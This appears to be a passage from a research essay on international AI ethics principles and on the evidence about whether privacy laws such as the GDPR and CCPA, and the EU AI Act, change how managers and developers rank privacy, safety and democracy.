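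UNESCO's text has by far the widest support. UNESCO's members in 2021 included China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. Governments with very different political systems thus agreed to include separate principles for privacy and for avoiding harm, but did not include a separate principle for democracy.

AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the principles' first supporters as the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. None of the 42 is in Africa. The count of 46 comes from the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch*. The principles also have influence beyond these countries, because the G20, which includes China, India and South Africa, based its own AI principles on them.

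In 2019, the heading of the OECD's second principle was "human-centred values and fairness", and the rule of law, democratic values and privacy appeared only in the text below. The current heading names all three as well as fairness. Tidjon and Khomh, who used the older version, concluded that the OECD principles left out privacy. Counting only the headings in that version would also have missed democracy.

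The Council of Europe's convention is the most explicit about democracy and has the least support. It is open to countries outside Europe, as the CAIDP notes in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), but the Dutch government's treaty database lists only five signatories from other continents: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and the EU isn't a member.

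No African government appears to have helped draft the Council of Europe's AI convention, since none is among the participants listed in Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. The convention also opened for signature on 5 September 2024, while the survey was under way, so it is very unlikely to have shaped the answers.

### Where regional and universal standards overlap

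These texts give some support to Baldwin and colleagues' interpretation. All three endorse harm prevention, and two emphasise democracy and the rule of law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, also includes the right to take part in government through genuine elections, so an analyst in Nairobi can have reasons to value democracy that don't come from European law.

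However, privacy has an equally good claim to being universal. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration protects everyone against "arbitrary interference with his privacy". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds more than 170 countries, repeats this protection. Most countries have also turned the principle into national law, as the earlier count of 162 countries with data privacy laws shows. If an analyst's priorities came from universal standards, privacy should be near the top of her list.

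Democracy has strong backing in Europe as an AI principle. It is among the aims in Article 1 of the EU's AI Act and in the title of the Council of Europe's AI convention. When the EU signed the convention, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "the European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported. The EU has since declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. Developers in the EU will therefore do much the same work to follow the convention as to follow the Act.

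A standard that applies everywhere also applies in Berlin and Boston, so it can't by itself explain why analysts there gave different answers. Developers might fall back on universal standards where regional law is weak, such as in a country without a privacy law, but many of the "other" countries already had one.

The fallback explanation also assumes that developers know the international texts, which the evidence gives some reason to doubt. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, far fewer organisations named the OECD principles as an influence than named the GDPR. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* found a similar pattern among Chinese academics. Of 110 papers that referred to ethical guidelines, 43 cited the GDPR and only 17 cited anything from an international organisation. Another 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Academics aren't developers, but these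 papers show that a regional law can become a reference point far outside its region, sometimes more easily than an international text.

### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" causes some of the confusion because it can mean that most states endorse a principle, that most people endorse it, or that it is valid for everyone. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of a principle when the others are not.

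Judged by signatures and votes, which are good evidence of what states endorse, harm prevention, privacy and transparency are universal, because every UNESCO member accepted them as principles for AI. Democracy has weaker support as a principle for AI specifically. A stricter test is whether a principle appears in every published guideline, and in some samples none passes. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that no principle appeared in all 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied. Fairness, however, appeared in all 36 that Fjeld and colleagues studied.

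Governments don't always share their citizens' values, so measuring popular support for a principle requires surveying the public. Democracy may have more support among the public than among governments. Afrobarometer, a network that runs opinion surveys in Africa, reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of people across 39 countries preferred democracy to any other kind of government. But people can want free elections without thinking that democracy should guide the design of an AI system such as a crop app.

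A better test would make people choose between AI systems, as *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) did with 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China. Each participant imagined a medical, financial or educational situation and made 11 choices between two AI systems with randomly generated traits. If people keep choosing the more private system even when it is worse in other ways, they value privacy enough to give something up for it. Four countries are too few to show what most people in the world want, and none is in Africa or Latin America, but the same method would work there.

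Counting who accepts a principle can't show that it is valid for everyone. Most governments permitted slavery in 1750, but few people today would say that this made it right. Someone who considers privacy a universal right believes that a government does wrong by ignoring it, however many other governments do the same. Philosophers disagree about whether any values are universal in this sense. The survey can't settle that question and doesn't need to, since a belief that democracy is valid for everyone may lead an analyst to put it first even if the belief is false. Researchers would have to ask analysts for their reasons to find out whether such a belief explains their choices.

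### Shared words and different meanings

Guidelines may name the same principle but mean different things by it. Corrêa and colleagues give an example from Fjeld and colleagues' work, in which two documents both count as supporting privacy although they differ on consent. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards allowed for AI systems to obtain more personal information than people had consented to share, without treating this as a breach of privacy. An Indian strategy paper argued that the public must become much more aware of data collection so that people could give meaningful consent.

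The 2024 preprint of *Worldwide AI Ethics* gives further examples. One guideline describes transparency as a duty to explain and a right to know, and includes audits. Another describes it as letting people "look under the hood", with explanations suited to each audience, but doesn't mention a right or audits. Some organisations define fairness as AI creating opportunities for everyone, and others as AI not harming people unjustly. Most guidelines hold developers accountable for their systems, but a few extend this responsibility to users or even to the algorithms.

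Democracy and the rule of law are at least as open to interpretation. Both are among the "core socialist values" that China's Communist Party promotes, although China has one ruling party and no competitive national elections. Treaties also leave room for interpretation. The Council of Europe's convention lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", so companies in the two countries could face different duties under the same article.

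One reply is that people can share a value and still disagree about its details. A bank that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity would be unfair under both meanings of fairness. The researcher Elizabeth Seger, cited by Corrêa and colleagues, argues that broad principles are a useful starting point for regulation because each society can then fit the rules to its own context. On this view, governments need some vagueness to begin negotiating.

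The reply works well for cases that are wrong under every interpretation. It works less well for consent, because the Chinese and Indian documents differ on what privacy protects. It also doesn't justify comparing rankings. If an analyst in Lagos chooses democracy because she worries about surveillance, and one in Lyon chooses privacy for the same reason, the survey records a regional difference where there may be none. Researchers could check by giving both analysts the same design, such as a camera system for a polling station, and asking what they would change.

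## Experiments that told managers about regulation

One way to deal with confounders is to choose at random who receives information about a law. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, did this with more than a thousand managers in the United States. Managers who read about regulation considered some ethical issues more important and planned to use less AI. Reading about privacy law raised their ratings of privacy, but it raised their ratings of safety by nearly as much.

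The detailed figures come from the same four researchers' earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). In August 2019 they used SurveyMonkey's panel to recruit owners, executives and managers in healthcare, transport and retail. They received 2,610 responses, then dropped people who weren't managers, worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, said they hadn't paid full attention, or finished implausibly fast. This left 1,245 managers, two-thirds of them women.

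### How random assignment deals with confounders

The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of five short texts to read. A hospital manager in Boston was as likely to read about privacy law as a retail manager in Dallas, so sector couldn't bias the results as it could in the earlier made-up example. Cultural background, type of employer and prior interest in privacy should also be about the same across the groups, even if nobody measured them. Any difference between the groups' answers must then come from either the texts or chance.

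Chance can still make the groups uneven. Black managers made up 22% of the group that read about a general AI law, compared with 15% of the control group. This could have affected the results, because black respondents tended to give higher ratings in Jakesch and colleagues' survey. Lee and colleagues therefore adjusted their estimates for race, gender, age, education, industry, state, company size and other factors.

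The researchers controlled what the managers read, but not which laws applied to them. Whether the CCPA covered a manager's employer didn't depend on which text the manager read. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a reminder about the law, which could differ a lot from the effect of working under it for years.

### What the managers read and answered

All five texts began with the same paragraph about companies that were already benefiting from AI. The rest differed.

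| Group | What the second part described | Ethical issues it named |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The need to fit AI into business strategy, with no mention of law | Transparency, bias, safety and privacy |
| General AI law | The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies disclose how their AI systems work and affect people | Safety, fairness, bias and privacy |
| Agency rules | The regulator for the manager's own industry: medicines, road safety or consumer protection | Varied by industry |
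| Existing law | Liability for negligence, and employment and civil rights law | Harm to the public, and liability for hiring and firing |
| Privacy law | The CCPA, and similar laws expected in other states | Privacy, and disclosure of how companies use personal data |

The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, the importance of five issues: layoffs and other labour issues, racial and gender bias, safety and accidents, privacy and data security, and transparency and explainability. They also said how many business processes they would use AI in over the next year and how they would divide an AI budget. The survey took an average of 7.3 minutes, so the answers show only the immediate effect of what they had read.

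The control text also mentioned privacy, but the privacy-law group read a whole paragraph about it. A paragraph about customers leaving a company after a data leak might have had the same effect without mentioning any law.

Managers given the general text read that the Algorithmic Accountability Act was expected to take effect in 2020. It did not take effect that year. Larsen and Lee (2022) report in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* that the bill had stalled in Congress and that its supporters introduced a new version in February 2022. The managers were therefore reacting to a law they only expected to face, as developers in 2024 may have been with the EU AI Act.

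### Effects on the importance of each issue

The next table shows how much more important each issue was to managers who read about regulation than to the control group. The statistical model treats the five answers as bands on a continuous scale of importance and measures effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.23 would move a manager from the middle of the control group to about its 59th percentile. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

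| Issue | General AI law | Agency rules | Existing law | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and accidents | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.49) | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.45) | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) |
| Privacy and data security | 0.01 (−0.16 to 0.17) | 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.29) | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.39) | 0.23 (0.02 to 0.44) |
| Transparency and explainability | 0.04 (−0.12 to 0.21) | 0.22 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.16 (−0.03 to 0.34) | 0.16 (−0.05 to 0.36) |
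| Bias and discrimination | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.21) | 0.15 (−0.03 to 0.33) | 0.01 (−0.20 to 0.22) | 0.13 (−0.07 to 0.34) |
| Labour issues | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | 0.04 (−0.15 to 0.22) | 0.08 (−0.13 to 0.30) | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.34) |

All 20 estimates are positive, and seven are significant at the 0.05 level, where chance alone would produce about one. But they all rely on the same control group of about 240 people. If those people happened to rate safety unusually low, every text would appear to raise it. At a stricter threshold of 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20), only the effect of the agency texts on safety would remain significant.

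Safety is the only issue that all four texts raised significantly. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' summary for Brookings, suggests that managers respond more to safety because accidents are concrete and easier to measure than bias or a lack of transparency.

### Whether privacy law raised privacy in particular

Reading about privacy law raised managers' ratings of privacy by 0.23, safety by 0.19, transparency by 0.16, labour issues by 0.15 and bias by 0.13. The legal explanation predicts this order, but the differences between the increases are small. Lee and colleagues didn't publish a test of whether privacy rose more than the other issues. A rough calculation suggests that none of the differences would be statistically significant, even if managers who rated one issue highly strongly tended to rate the others highly too.

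Comparing the two texts gives the legal explanation slightly more support. The privacy text raised privacy by 0.22 more than the general text did, with a p-value of about 0.02 by a rough calculation that allows for the shared control group. The general text had listed privacy among the effects that companies must report, but that brief mention apparently wasn't enough to raise it as much.

But the text about existing law raised the importance managers gave to privacy almost as much as the privacy text did, without mentioning privacy. It mentioned civil rights and employment law, which deal with discrimination, yet it had almost no effect on the importance they gave to bias. If managers simply adopted the priorities of whichever law they read about, this text should have raised the importance of bias and not of privacy. Perhaps the thought of being sued made them worry about whatever they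 already considered their company's most likely legal problem.

The results for transport companies were similar. Their agency text said that the road safety regulator wanted to remove "unnecessary barriers" and was issuing voluntary guidance for self-driving vehicles. Managers who read it rated safety 0.57 higher than the control group did, the largest effect on any ethical issue in any industry. Only about 50 transport managers read the text, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, reading about lighter regulation seems to have made safety more important to them, presumably because it made them think about accidents.

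In retail, the general text even lowered the importance managers gave to privacy, by 0.25. Lee and colleagues suggest that a single broad law might reassure retailers because the rules would be clearer. This was one of 60 estimates by industry, though, and a few of those will be significant by chance.

Reading about any kind of regulation raised the importance managers gave to safety, but there is only weak evidence that reading about privacy law made them give more importance to privacy in particular. A text that raises the importance of several issues by similar amounts also leaves their ranking mostly unchanged, and the legal explanation is about how developers rank principles.

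Across all five groups, these American managers gave privacy the highest average score, 3.93 out of 5, ahead of safety at 3.74 and transparency at 3.65. The texts can't explain that lead, because on average they raised the score for safety more than the score for privacy. Compliance with the CCPA can't fully explain it either, because the managers answered several months before that law took effect.

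The strong effect on safety is hard to reconcile with the regional rankings of harm prevention. If hearing about regulation makes people care more about safety, harm prevention should rank high in Europe, where practitioners hear a great deal about regulation. But in Baldwin and colleagues' survey, only analysts outside Europe and North America ranked it second.

### Lower intentions to use AI

Managers planned to use AI in an average of 3.4 business processes over the next year. All four texts about regulation lowered this number, although the effect of the agency texts could be due to chance.

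| Text | Change in number of processes | 95% confidence interval | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55 | −1.06 to −0.04 | −16% |
| Agency rules | −0.39 | −0.87 to 0.10 | −11% |
| Existing law | −0.62 | −1.10 to −0.14 | −18% |
| Privacy law | −0.44 | −0.83 to −0.06 | −13% |

The privacy result is less certain than it looks because the fall was 0.30 and not significant before the researchers adjusted for differences between the managers.

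The privacy text cut intended AI use by about 21% among companies with annual revenue below $10 million, compared with about 2% among larger ones. This also counts against an explanation based on legal coverage, because none of the smaller companies met the CCPA's revenue threshold and many of them probably wouldn't have had to follow the law. But the text said the law would affect "all businesses" that trade Californians' personal information and left out the size tests, so these managers may have changed their plans because of a duty their companies didn't have.

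With fewer AI projects, developers would also face different ethical questions. Suppose a retailer drops a plan to predict customers' purchases after its managers read about privacy law. The retailer will use less personal data than it had planned, even though its developers' views on privacy haven't changed.

Managers' planned AI use can fall without a threat of regulation. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed short videos to about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. A video about AI replacing workers lowered the managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The general AI law had lowered planned use by about 0.2 standard deviations in 2019, although the two studies measured intentions differently. Managers may become more cautious after almost any unwelcome news about AI.

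### From American managers to AI developers

Lee and colleagues surveyed people who decide whether a company uses AI, and many of them probably bought their systems from someone else. When asked who is mainly responsible for AI-related ethical issues in their business, 39% chose managers, 21% the vendors of AI packages and only 17% engineers. Managers who take responsibility for ethics may pass a new concern on to developers through budgets and requirements, but the researchers didn't follow them long enough to find out.

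Managers who read about the general AI law moved three percentage points of their AI budget to strategy, partly from staff training. The privacy text had almost no effect on strategy spending, even though it made managers consider privacy more important. The budgets were hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledge in the Brookings summary that they measured intentions, not behaviour.

All the managers worked in the United States, and only about 9% were in California, so roughly two dozen Californians read the privacy text. That is far too few to test whether the text had more effect where the CCPA protects residents. The managers answered in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. By November 2025, about three-quarters of the managers in Merritt and colleagues' survey said their teams used AI at least a few times a week. Managers with that much experience of AI may already have firm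 views on privacy, or they may respond more strongly to a law that now affects their daily work.

Little comparable evidence comes from the EU. Weisstanner and van Kersbergen (2025), in *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, gave managers at Danish companies information about AI's economic effects and its regulation. The information partly increased the managers' expressed concern about AI but didn't significantly change which policies they supported. Managers at companies with extensive AI experience were more likely both to express concern and to oppose regulation. The study measured support for policies such as regulation and retraining, so it can't show whether the information changed how managers rank privacy or transparency.

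### Telling website owners about the GDPR

A German experiment bears more directly on the legal explanation in one respect, because it measured what people did. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), Maass, Stöver and colleagues looked for websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. A German court had ruled it unlawful to leave this setting off. The researchers found the fault on 12.7% of about 1.3 million German sites and selected 4,594 owners for the experiment.

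They randomly assigned the owners to receive a letter, an email or nothing. The message came from a private citizen, a university's computer scientists or a university's legal researchers. It described the fault as harmful to visitors' privacy, as a violation of the GDPR, or as a violation that could lead to a fine. The owners didn't know they were in a study. Software checked their sites four times a day.

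Within two months, 56.6% of the owners who received a message had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of those who received none. The repair rate was 33.9% for emails in which computer scientists warned about privacy, and 76.3% for letters in which legal researchers described a legal problem. According to Maass's conference slides, *Effective Notification Campaigns* (2021), each combination of sender and message covered roughly 300 sites for letters and 150 for emails, so that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

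The two messages differed in sender and medium as well as wording, so the law can't explain the whole gap. Maass and colleagues tested every combination, so they could compare the wordings separately, and they conclude that presenting the fault as a legal problem increased repairs. This comparison is imperfect because all the reminder letters from the legal researchers mistakenly mentioned fines, including those to owners whose first letter had mentioned only privacy.

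The emails about privacy also worked, even though they didn't mention the law. Their recipients fixed the fault at more than three times the control group's rate. Many owners may not have known about the fault. Of the 477 who later answered a survey, 19.5% said they hadn't known their site used Google Analytics. Changing one setting takes little effort, so an owner could fix the fault while still considering privacy less important than sales. The experiment therefore shows that mentioning the law can change practice, but it provides little evidence about owners' priorities.

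No published experiment seems to have given AI developers information about the EU AI Act in this way. Researchers could adapt the German design by showing analysts in several countries a description of a hiring tool. One group would see no warning, another would see a warning about applicants' privacy, and a third would see the same warning with the relevant law added. The analysts would rank the nine principles and write requirements for the tool, then do both again a month later. If privacy moved up the ranking only in the group told about the law, and was still higher a month later, that would be much stronger evidence that laws explain the differences than the managers' answers in 2019.

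## How firms and developers acted once privacy laws applied

The experiments measured reactions to a short text or a letter, over minutes or weeks. Companies have worked under the GDPR for more than eight years, so their conduct can show the longer-term effects of a privacy law. If the legal explanation is right, the law should have led developers to give privacy a higher priority, as well as adding tasks to their work. Most studies record only the tasks, so we have to infer whether developers' priorities changed.

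### AI start-ups with GDPR experience

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, asked AI start-ups whether they had ever given up data on ethical grounds, which is expensive for a young company that needs the data to build its product. They received 225 responses between January and March 2021, almost 80% of them from the United States, Canada and Europe. Only 6% of the companies contacted replied, and those that had thought about ethics may have been more likely to do so.

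Of the 160 start-ups in the main analysis, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. Those principles had led 37 to turn down business, 33 to stop using some of their training data and 10 to dismiss an employee. The survey didn't measure how much money this cost. Refusing a customer loses revenue immediately, while dropping data can make a product less accurate or delay it, and a start-up may not survive a long delay.

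Sixty-three percent of the start-ups had GDPR experience, meaning they had created a job for compliance, moved resources to compliance or deleted data to comply. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often these start-ups reported each action than start-ups without GDPR experience. It also gives the same comparison for start-ups that worked with another technology company to get data. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 0.05 level.

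| What the start-up reported | With GDPR experience | With a data partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Having ethical AI principles | +24* | +23* |
| Dropping training data because of them | +18* | +15* |
| Turning down business because of them | +8 | +23* |
| Dismissing an employee because of them | +5 | +10* |
| Considering diversity when choosing training data | +12 | +19* |
| Training staff about unconscious bias | +14 | +5 |

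The paper's abstract links experience with GDPR to both turning down business and dropping data, but the difference in turning down business could easily be due to chance.

Even the link between GDPR experience and dropping data is weaker than it looks. Only start-ups with principles could report acting on them, and about 35% of those had dropped data. Start-ups with GDPR experience were 24 percentage points more likely to have principles, which by itself would make them 8 or 9 points more likely to report dropping data, about half of the 18-point gap observed. Some of the rest may come from counting one deletion twice. A start-up that deleted old customer records to comply with the GDPR counts as having GDPR experience, and its founder might also describe the deletion as following the company's principles.

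The survey can't show which came first, and Bessen and colleagues don't claim that the GDPR caused any of this. A founder who cares about privacy might hire a compliance officer early and write AI principles in the same month. Start-ups with a data partnership took all three costly steps more often, which also fits an explanation based on clients and business partners. Bessen and colleagues think start-ups probably follow norms from their customers' industries or from large technology companies.

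Ethical AI principles were about as common among start-ups in North America (61%) as in Europe (58%), and the links with GDPR experience didn't differ significantly between American and European start-ups. This is consistent with the prediction that priorities follow legal coverage more closely than location. But "ethical AI principles" could mean almost anything, and the survey had no question about which principle came first. The results therefore link GDPR experience to some changes in practice, but they don't show whether anyone at these companies came to rank privacy higher.

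### When EU rules should spread abroad

The GDPR applies to some companies outside the EU, but the Brussels effect goes further, with companies giving EU protections to people whom EU law doesn't cover. If this effect were strong, developers in Ohio and Berlin would do much the same privacy work, and the GDPR could not easily explain a regional gap.

*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) lists the five conditions that the legal scholar Anu Bradford set for the Brussels Effect, an idea she developed. The market must be large, its regulators capable, and its rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it difficult to treat markets separately. The EU arguably meets the first four conditions for consumer data, so most of the disagreement is about the fifth.

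Suppose a photo-sharing app has users in the EU and the United States. Each year, a separate American version costs $400,000, and giving American users the EU protections costs $2 per person in lost advertising. With 100,000 American users, the protections cost $200,000, so one version for everyone is cheaper. With a million American users, they cost $2 million, so the company saves money by running two versions.

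If costs drive the Brussels effect, small companies should extend EU protections to customers elsewhere more often than large ones, and so should companies with mostly European customers. The effect should be weak for protections that staff can easily grant by country, such as deleting a user's data on request, and stronger for changes to a product's basic design. A company may also extend the protections because its customers everywhere value privacy, which Frankenreiter treats as a different mechanism. In that case the company is responding to demand, and the EU rule may only have made it notice that demand.

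### Privacy policies before and after the GDPR

Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Between April and July 2018, as the GDPR took effect, the policies shown to American users grew by about 17% on average, while those on the European sites grew by about 60%.

The text that firms added to their privacy policies often did not benefit Americans. Pinterest's new American policy described rights to see, correct and delete personal data, but offered them only to users in the European Economic Area. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites but did not change the American one.

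Frankenreiter and a colleague checked by hand whether the policies of 150 of the American sites met nine GDPR requirements. In October 2018, the policies met an average of 2.98 requirements for European users and 1.23 for American users. Europeans got better terms on 58 of the sites. Fifty-two sites met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans.

Some companies extended the new rights to everyone, though apparently not to save money. Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to treat Americans and Europeans alike, the opposite of what you would expect from the photo app's costs. The share of visitors from the EU made no significant difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend the rights, presumably because their customers have obvious reasons to worry about privacy. Frankenreiter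 suggests that the largest platforms may also have hoped to convince American politicians that no new privacy law was needed.

For most of these companies, the GDPR seems to have added a duty towards Europeans without making privacy a higher priority overall. A company that had come to value privacy for its own sake would have little reason to write "if you're an EEA user" into its policy. However, lawyers and managers usually decide what a privacy policy promises, so this is evidence about the priorities of employers rather than developers. A developer at Pinterest may have wanted everyone to have the same rights.

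### Changes that did cross borders

Google and Facebook are the usual examples of the Brussels effect, since both announced new privacy policies in 2018 for users everywhere. But even Facebook made exceptions, such as switching on face recognition automatically for many Americans while Europeans had to switch it on themselves.

The code inside websites provides better evidence. Many sites include third-party services, such as advertising and analytics tools, that collect data about visitors. Peukert and colleagues found that websites reduced their use of these services after the GDPR took effect, including in situations the law didn't cover. Frankenreiter considers their study perhaps the strongest evidence for the effect. *From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) cites Sanchez-Rola and colleagues, who similarly found that the GDPR affected tracking on American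 websites about as much as on European ones. It also cites research that found changes in the permissions apps request.

*The Impact of the GDPR on Online Tracking* (2024), by contrast, found that the location of both the user and the website mattered. It compared how tracking changed after the law took effect for different pairs of users and sites, using American users on non-EU sites as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, tracking fell most when EU users visited EU sites. The relative fall was smaller, about 1.9 trackers (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6), when EU users visited non-EU sites. Some non-EU sites therefore seem to have protected visitors differently depending on where the visitors were.

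These results conflict less than they appear to, because tracking could have fallen worldwide and fallen further for Europeans. The tracking study measured how much further tracking fell for EU users than for a comparison group of American users. If websites had removed a tracker for everyone, both groups would have lost it and the comparison would have shown no effect. The study's method assumes that this didn't happen, and according to the paper, the GDPR's true impact would be larger if it did.

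The pattern also fits the difference between granting users rights and changing a product's design. A company can limit deletion rights to Europeans with one sentence in its privacy policy, but removing an analytics tool only for European visitors takes extra engineering. Developers outside the EU are therefore most likely to do GDPR work when it changes a part of the product that all users share. They may do this work without having any legal duty to local users or considering privacy more important than before. Regional differences would then be smaller in surveys of developers' practices than in surveys of their values.

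### What software teams learned from the GDPR

Ayalon and colleagues tried to separate the GDPR's effect on developers' practices from its effect on their attitudes. Between March and June 2020 they surveyed 156 developers in the United States, of whom about 29% worked for employers that operated in Europe. The developers rated how important the GDPR was at work and how seriously their organisation took privacy, which the researchers call its privacy climate. They also rated their own attitudes to privacy and how often they used practices such as restricting access to personal data.

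The researchers estimated the links between these four measures in one model. A coefficient of 0.5 between two measures means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first tend to score half a standard deviation higher on the second, after accounting for the other measures.

| Link | Coefficient | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the GDPR to practices | 0.70 | Yes |
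| Importance of the GDPR to attitudes | 0.14 | No |
| Importance of the GDPR to privacy climate | 0.46 | Yes |
| Privacy climate to attitudes | 0.41 | Yes |
| Attitudes to practices | 0.35 | Yes |
| Privacy climate to practices | 0.02 | No |

The GDPR had a strong direct link with what developers did, but was linked to what they believed through the organisation. Its indirect link with practice, through the organisation and then developers' beliefs, was about 0.07 (the product of the three coefficients along that path, 0.46 × 0.41 × 0.35), a tenth of the direct one. On these figures, most of the GDPR's association with practice did not involve a change in attitudes.

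The estimate of the direct link is probably too high, though, because one statement used to measure the GDPR's importance, "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information", already describes a practice. Developers whose companies had changed how they worked would score high on both measures. The estimated link with attitudes may be too low, because between 79% and 87% of the developers agreed with each attitude statement, which left little variation to explain. Each developer also answered only once, so the data can't show that the GDPR changed anything. Developers who already cared about privacy might simply notice the law more.

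The researchers tested whether the regions where an employer operated, and so the privacy laws that covered it, made a difference. They found no significant effect and dropped the regions from their final model, but with only 45 developers at companies active in Europe, they could have missed a moderate effect. Of all the developers, 43% said they at least occasionally collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later, which is the opposite of data minimisation.

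Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 362 people in 23 countries for *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*. Product managers, developers, testers and people in other roles defined privacy differently. According to Ayalon and colleagues, the survey also found that organisational culture shaped privacy practices more than regional regulation did.

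That is direct evidence against a simple legal explanation. But if the GDPR leads managers to discuss privacy more often, employees will experience this as part of the company's culture, and some of the law's effect will be counted as an effect of culture. The link between the GDPR and privacy climate in the American survey is consistent with this. The effect may be limited, though. Prybylo and colleagues found that people whose organisation had a chief privacy officer were more confident in its privacy measures, but the organisation's privacy outcomes were no better.

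None of these studies isolates the effect of the CCPA. In the American survey, all the developers lived in the United States, but 65% said they were familiar with the GDPR and 60% with the CCPA, which had applied for only a few months. Even so, the GDPR may have contributed as much as the CCPA to American developers' high ranking of privacy in 2024.

### Priority without the ability to comply

Developers can give privacy high priority and still fail to protect it. In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) asked 30 professional developers to implement requirements for a health app. Most of the solutions didn't comply with the GDPR, even when developers were reminded about privacy or could consult a privacy expert. The participants blamed a lack of knowledge and experience, and relied on existing implementations.

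The task had made privacy a priority, so the failures can't show that the developers thought it unimportant. Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2021), in *I'm all Ears!*, also studied why developers struggle to put GDPR principles into software, and found that developers were unfamiliar with the law and lacked suitable techniques. Small companies have particular trouble. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes interviews with 15 British technology start-ups whose efforts to comply were often misdirected. Poor compliance in a region is therefore weak evidence that its developers rank privacy low.

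Developers' workload may have changed more than how they think about privacy. *Privacy by designers* (Hadar and colleagues, 2018), based on research from before the GDPR applied, found that developers talked about privacy in terms of data security. This led them to focus mainly on outside threats, such as hackers, rather than on what their own company did with the data. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, technical security measures were still the most common answers about stored data, although the question invited such answers.

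Other developers do report a change. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (Iwaya and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 30 practitioners in nine countries. Ayalon and colleagues summarise its results as a positive shift in how practitioners thought about privacy, partly because of pressure from regulation, while their methods remained largely unstructured. This is the clearest report among these studies of a law changing a priority. However, the evidence relies on practitioners' memories of what they used to think, and those who agreed to be interviewed may care more about privacy than their colleagues do.

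### Preparing for the AI Act

In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) examined how the AI Act was changing requirements work. They interviewed ten experts, mostly in Germany, and then surveyed 15 professionals, including requirements engineers, for about two weeks up to 11 March 2026. Each respondent accounts for almost seven percentage points of the survey results, and the researchers found many of them through their own networks.

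Fourteen of the 15 respondents called the Act at least fairly important for their organisation or projects, but only one worked at an organisation that had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. The most common methods were checklists, tables or wiki pages, and AI tools in controlled settings. Nearly half spent less than ten hours a month working out which legal obligations applied and checking them. One said the main difficulty was finding the capacity to do this while under daily pressure to deliver.

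At the time, the high-risk duties were still due to start in August 2026. People working on high-risk systems rated the Act as more important than others did, but scored 40 out of 100 on the researchers' readiness index, compared with 60 for everyone else. If the approaching deadline had raised priorities, they should have scored higher. Only five people worked in high-risk settings, so one or two unusual companies could have produced this gap. Those five people may also have known more about what the Act would require and judged themselves more harshly.

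Respondents could call the Act important without considering transparency or harm prevention important. When asked about the risks of non-compliance, 12 of the 15 chose legal liability, 10 chose damage to reputation and 8 chose contractual or commercial consequences. The question invited legal answers, but the answers still fit a compliance task better than a change in values. The survey has no earlier figures for comparison, so it can't show whether anyone's ranking of the principles had changed.

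### Compliance and values

Legal duties may gradually teach developers to value privacy. A developer who has to justify every field on a form may begin to ask whether each field is necessary even when nobody requires them to ask. The interviews by Iwaya and colleagues support this interpretation, as does the American survey, which found an indirect path from the GDPR through the organisation to attitudes. The start-ups with GDPR experience also adopted AI principles more often, which the GDPR doesn't require, but their founders may have cared about ethics from the beginning.

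Law may instead narrow ethics to what someone can check. An auditor can verify that an app has a deletion button, but can't easily tell whether a team thought hard about whether to collect the data at all. In *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy*, Saha, Stäcker and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software developers in the EU and the United Kingdom about gaps between privacy policies and what software does. An important cause they identify is "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation appears to comply without making the software match its promises. If such gaps are common, Frankenreiter's comparison of privacy policies may even overstate how well companies treated Europeans.

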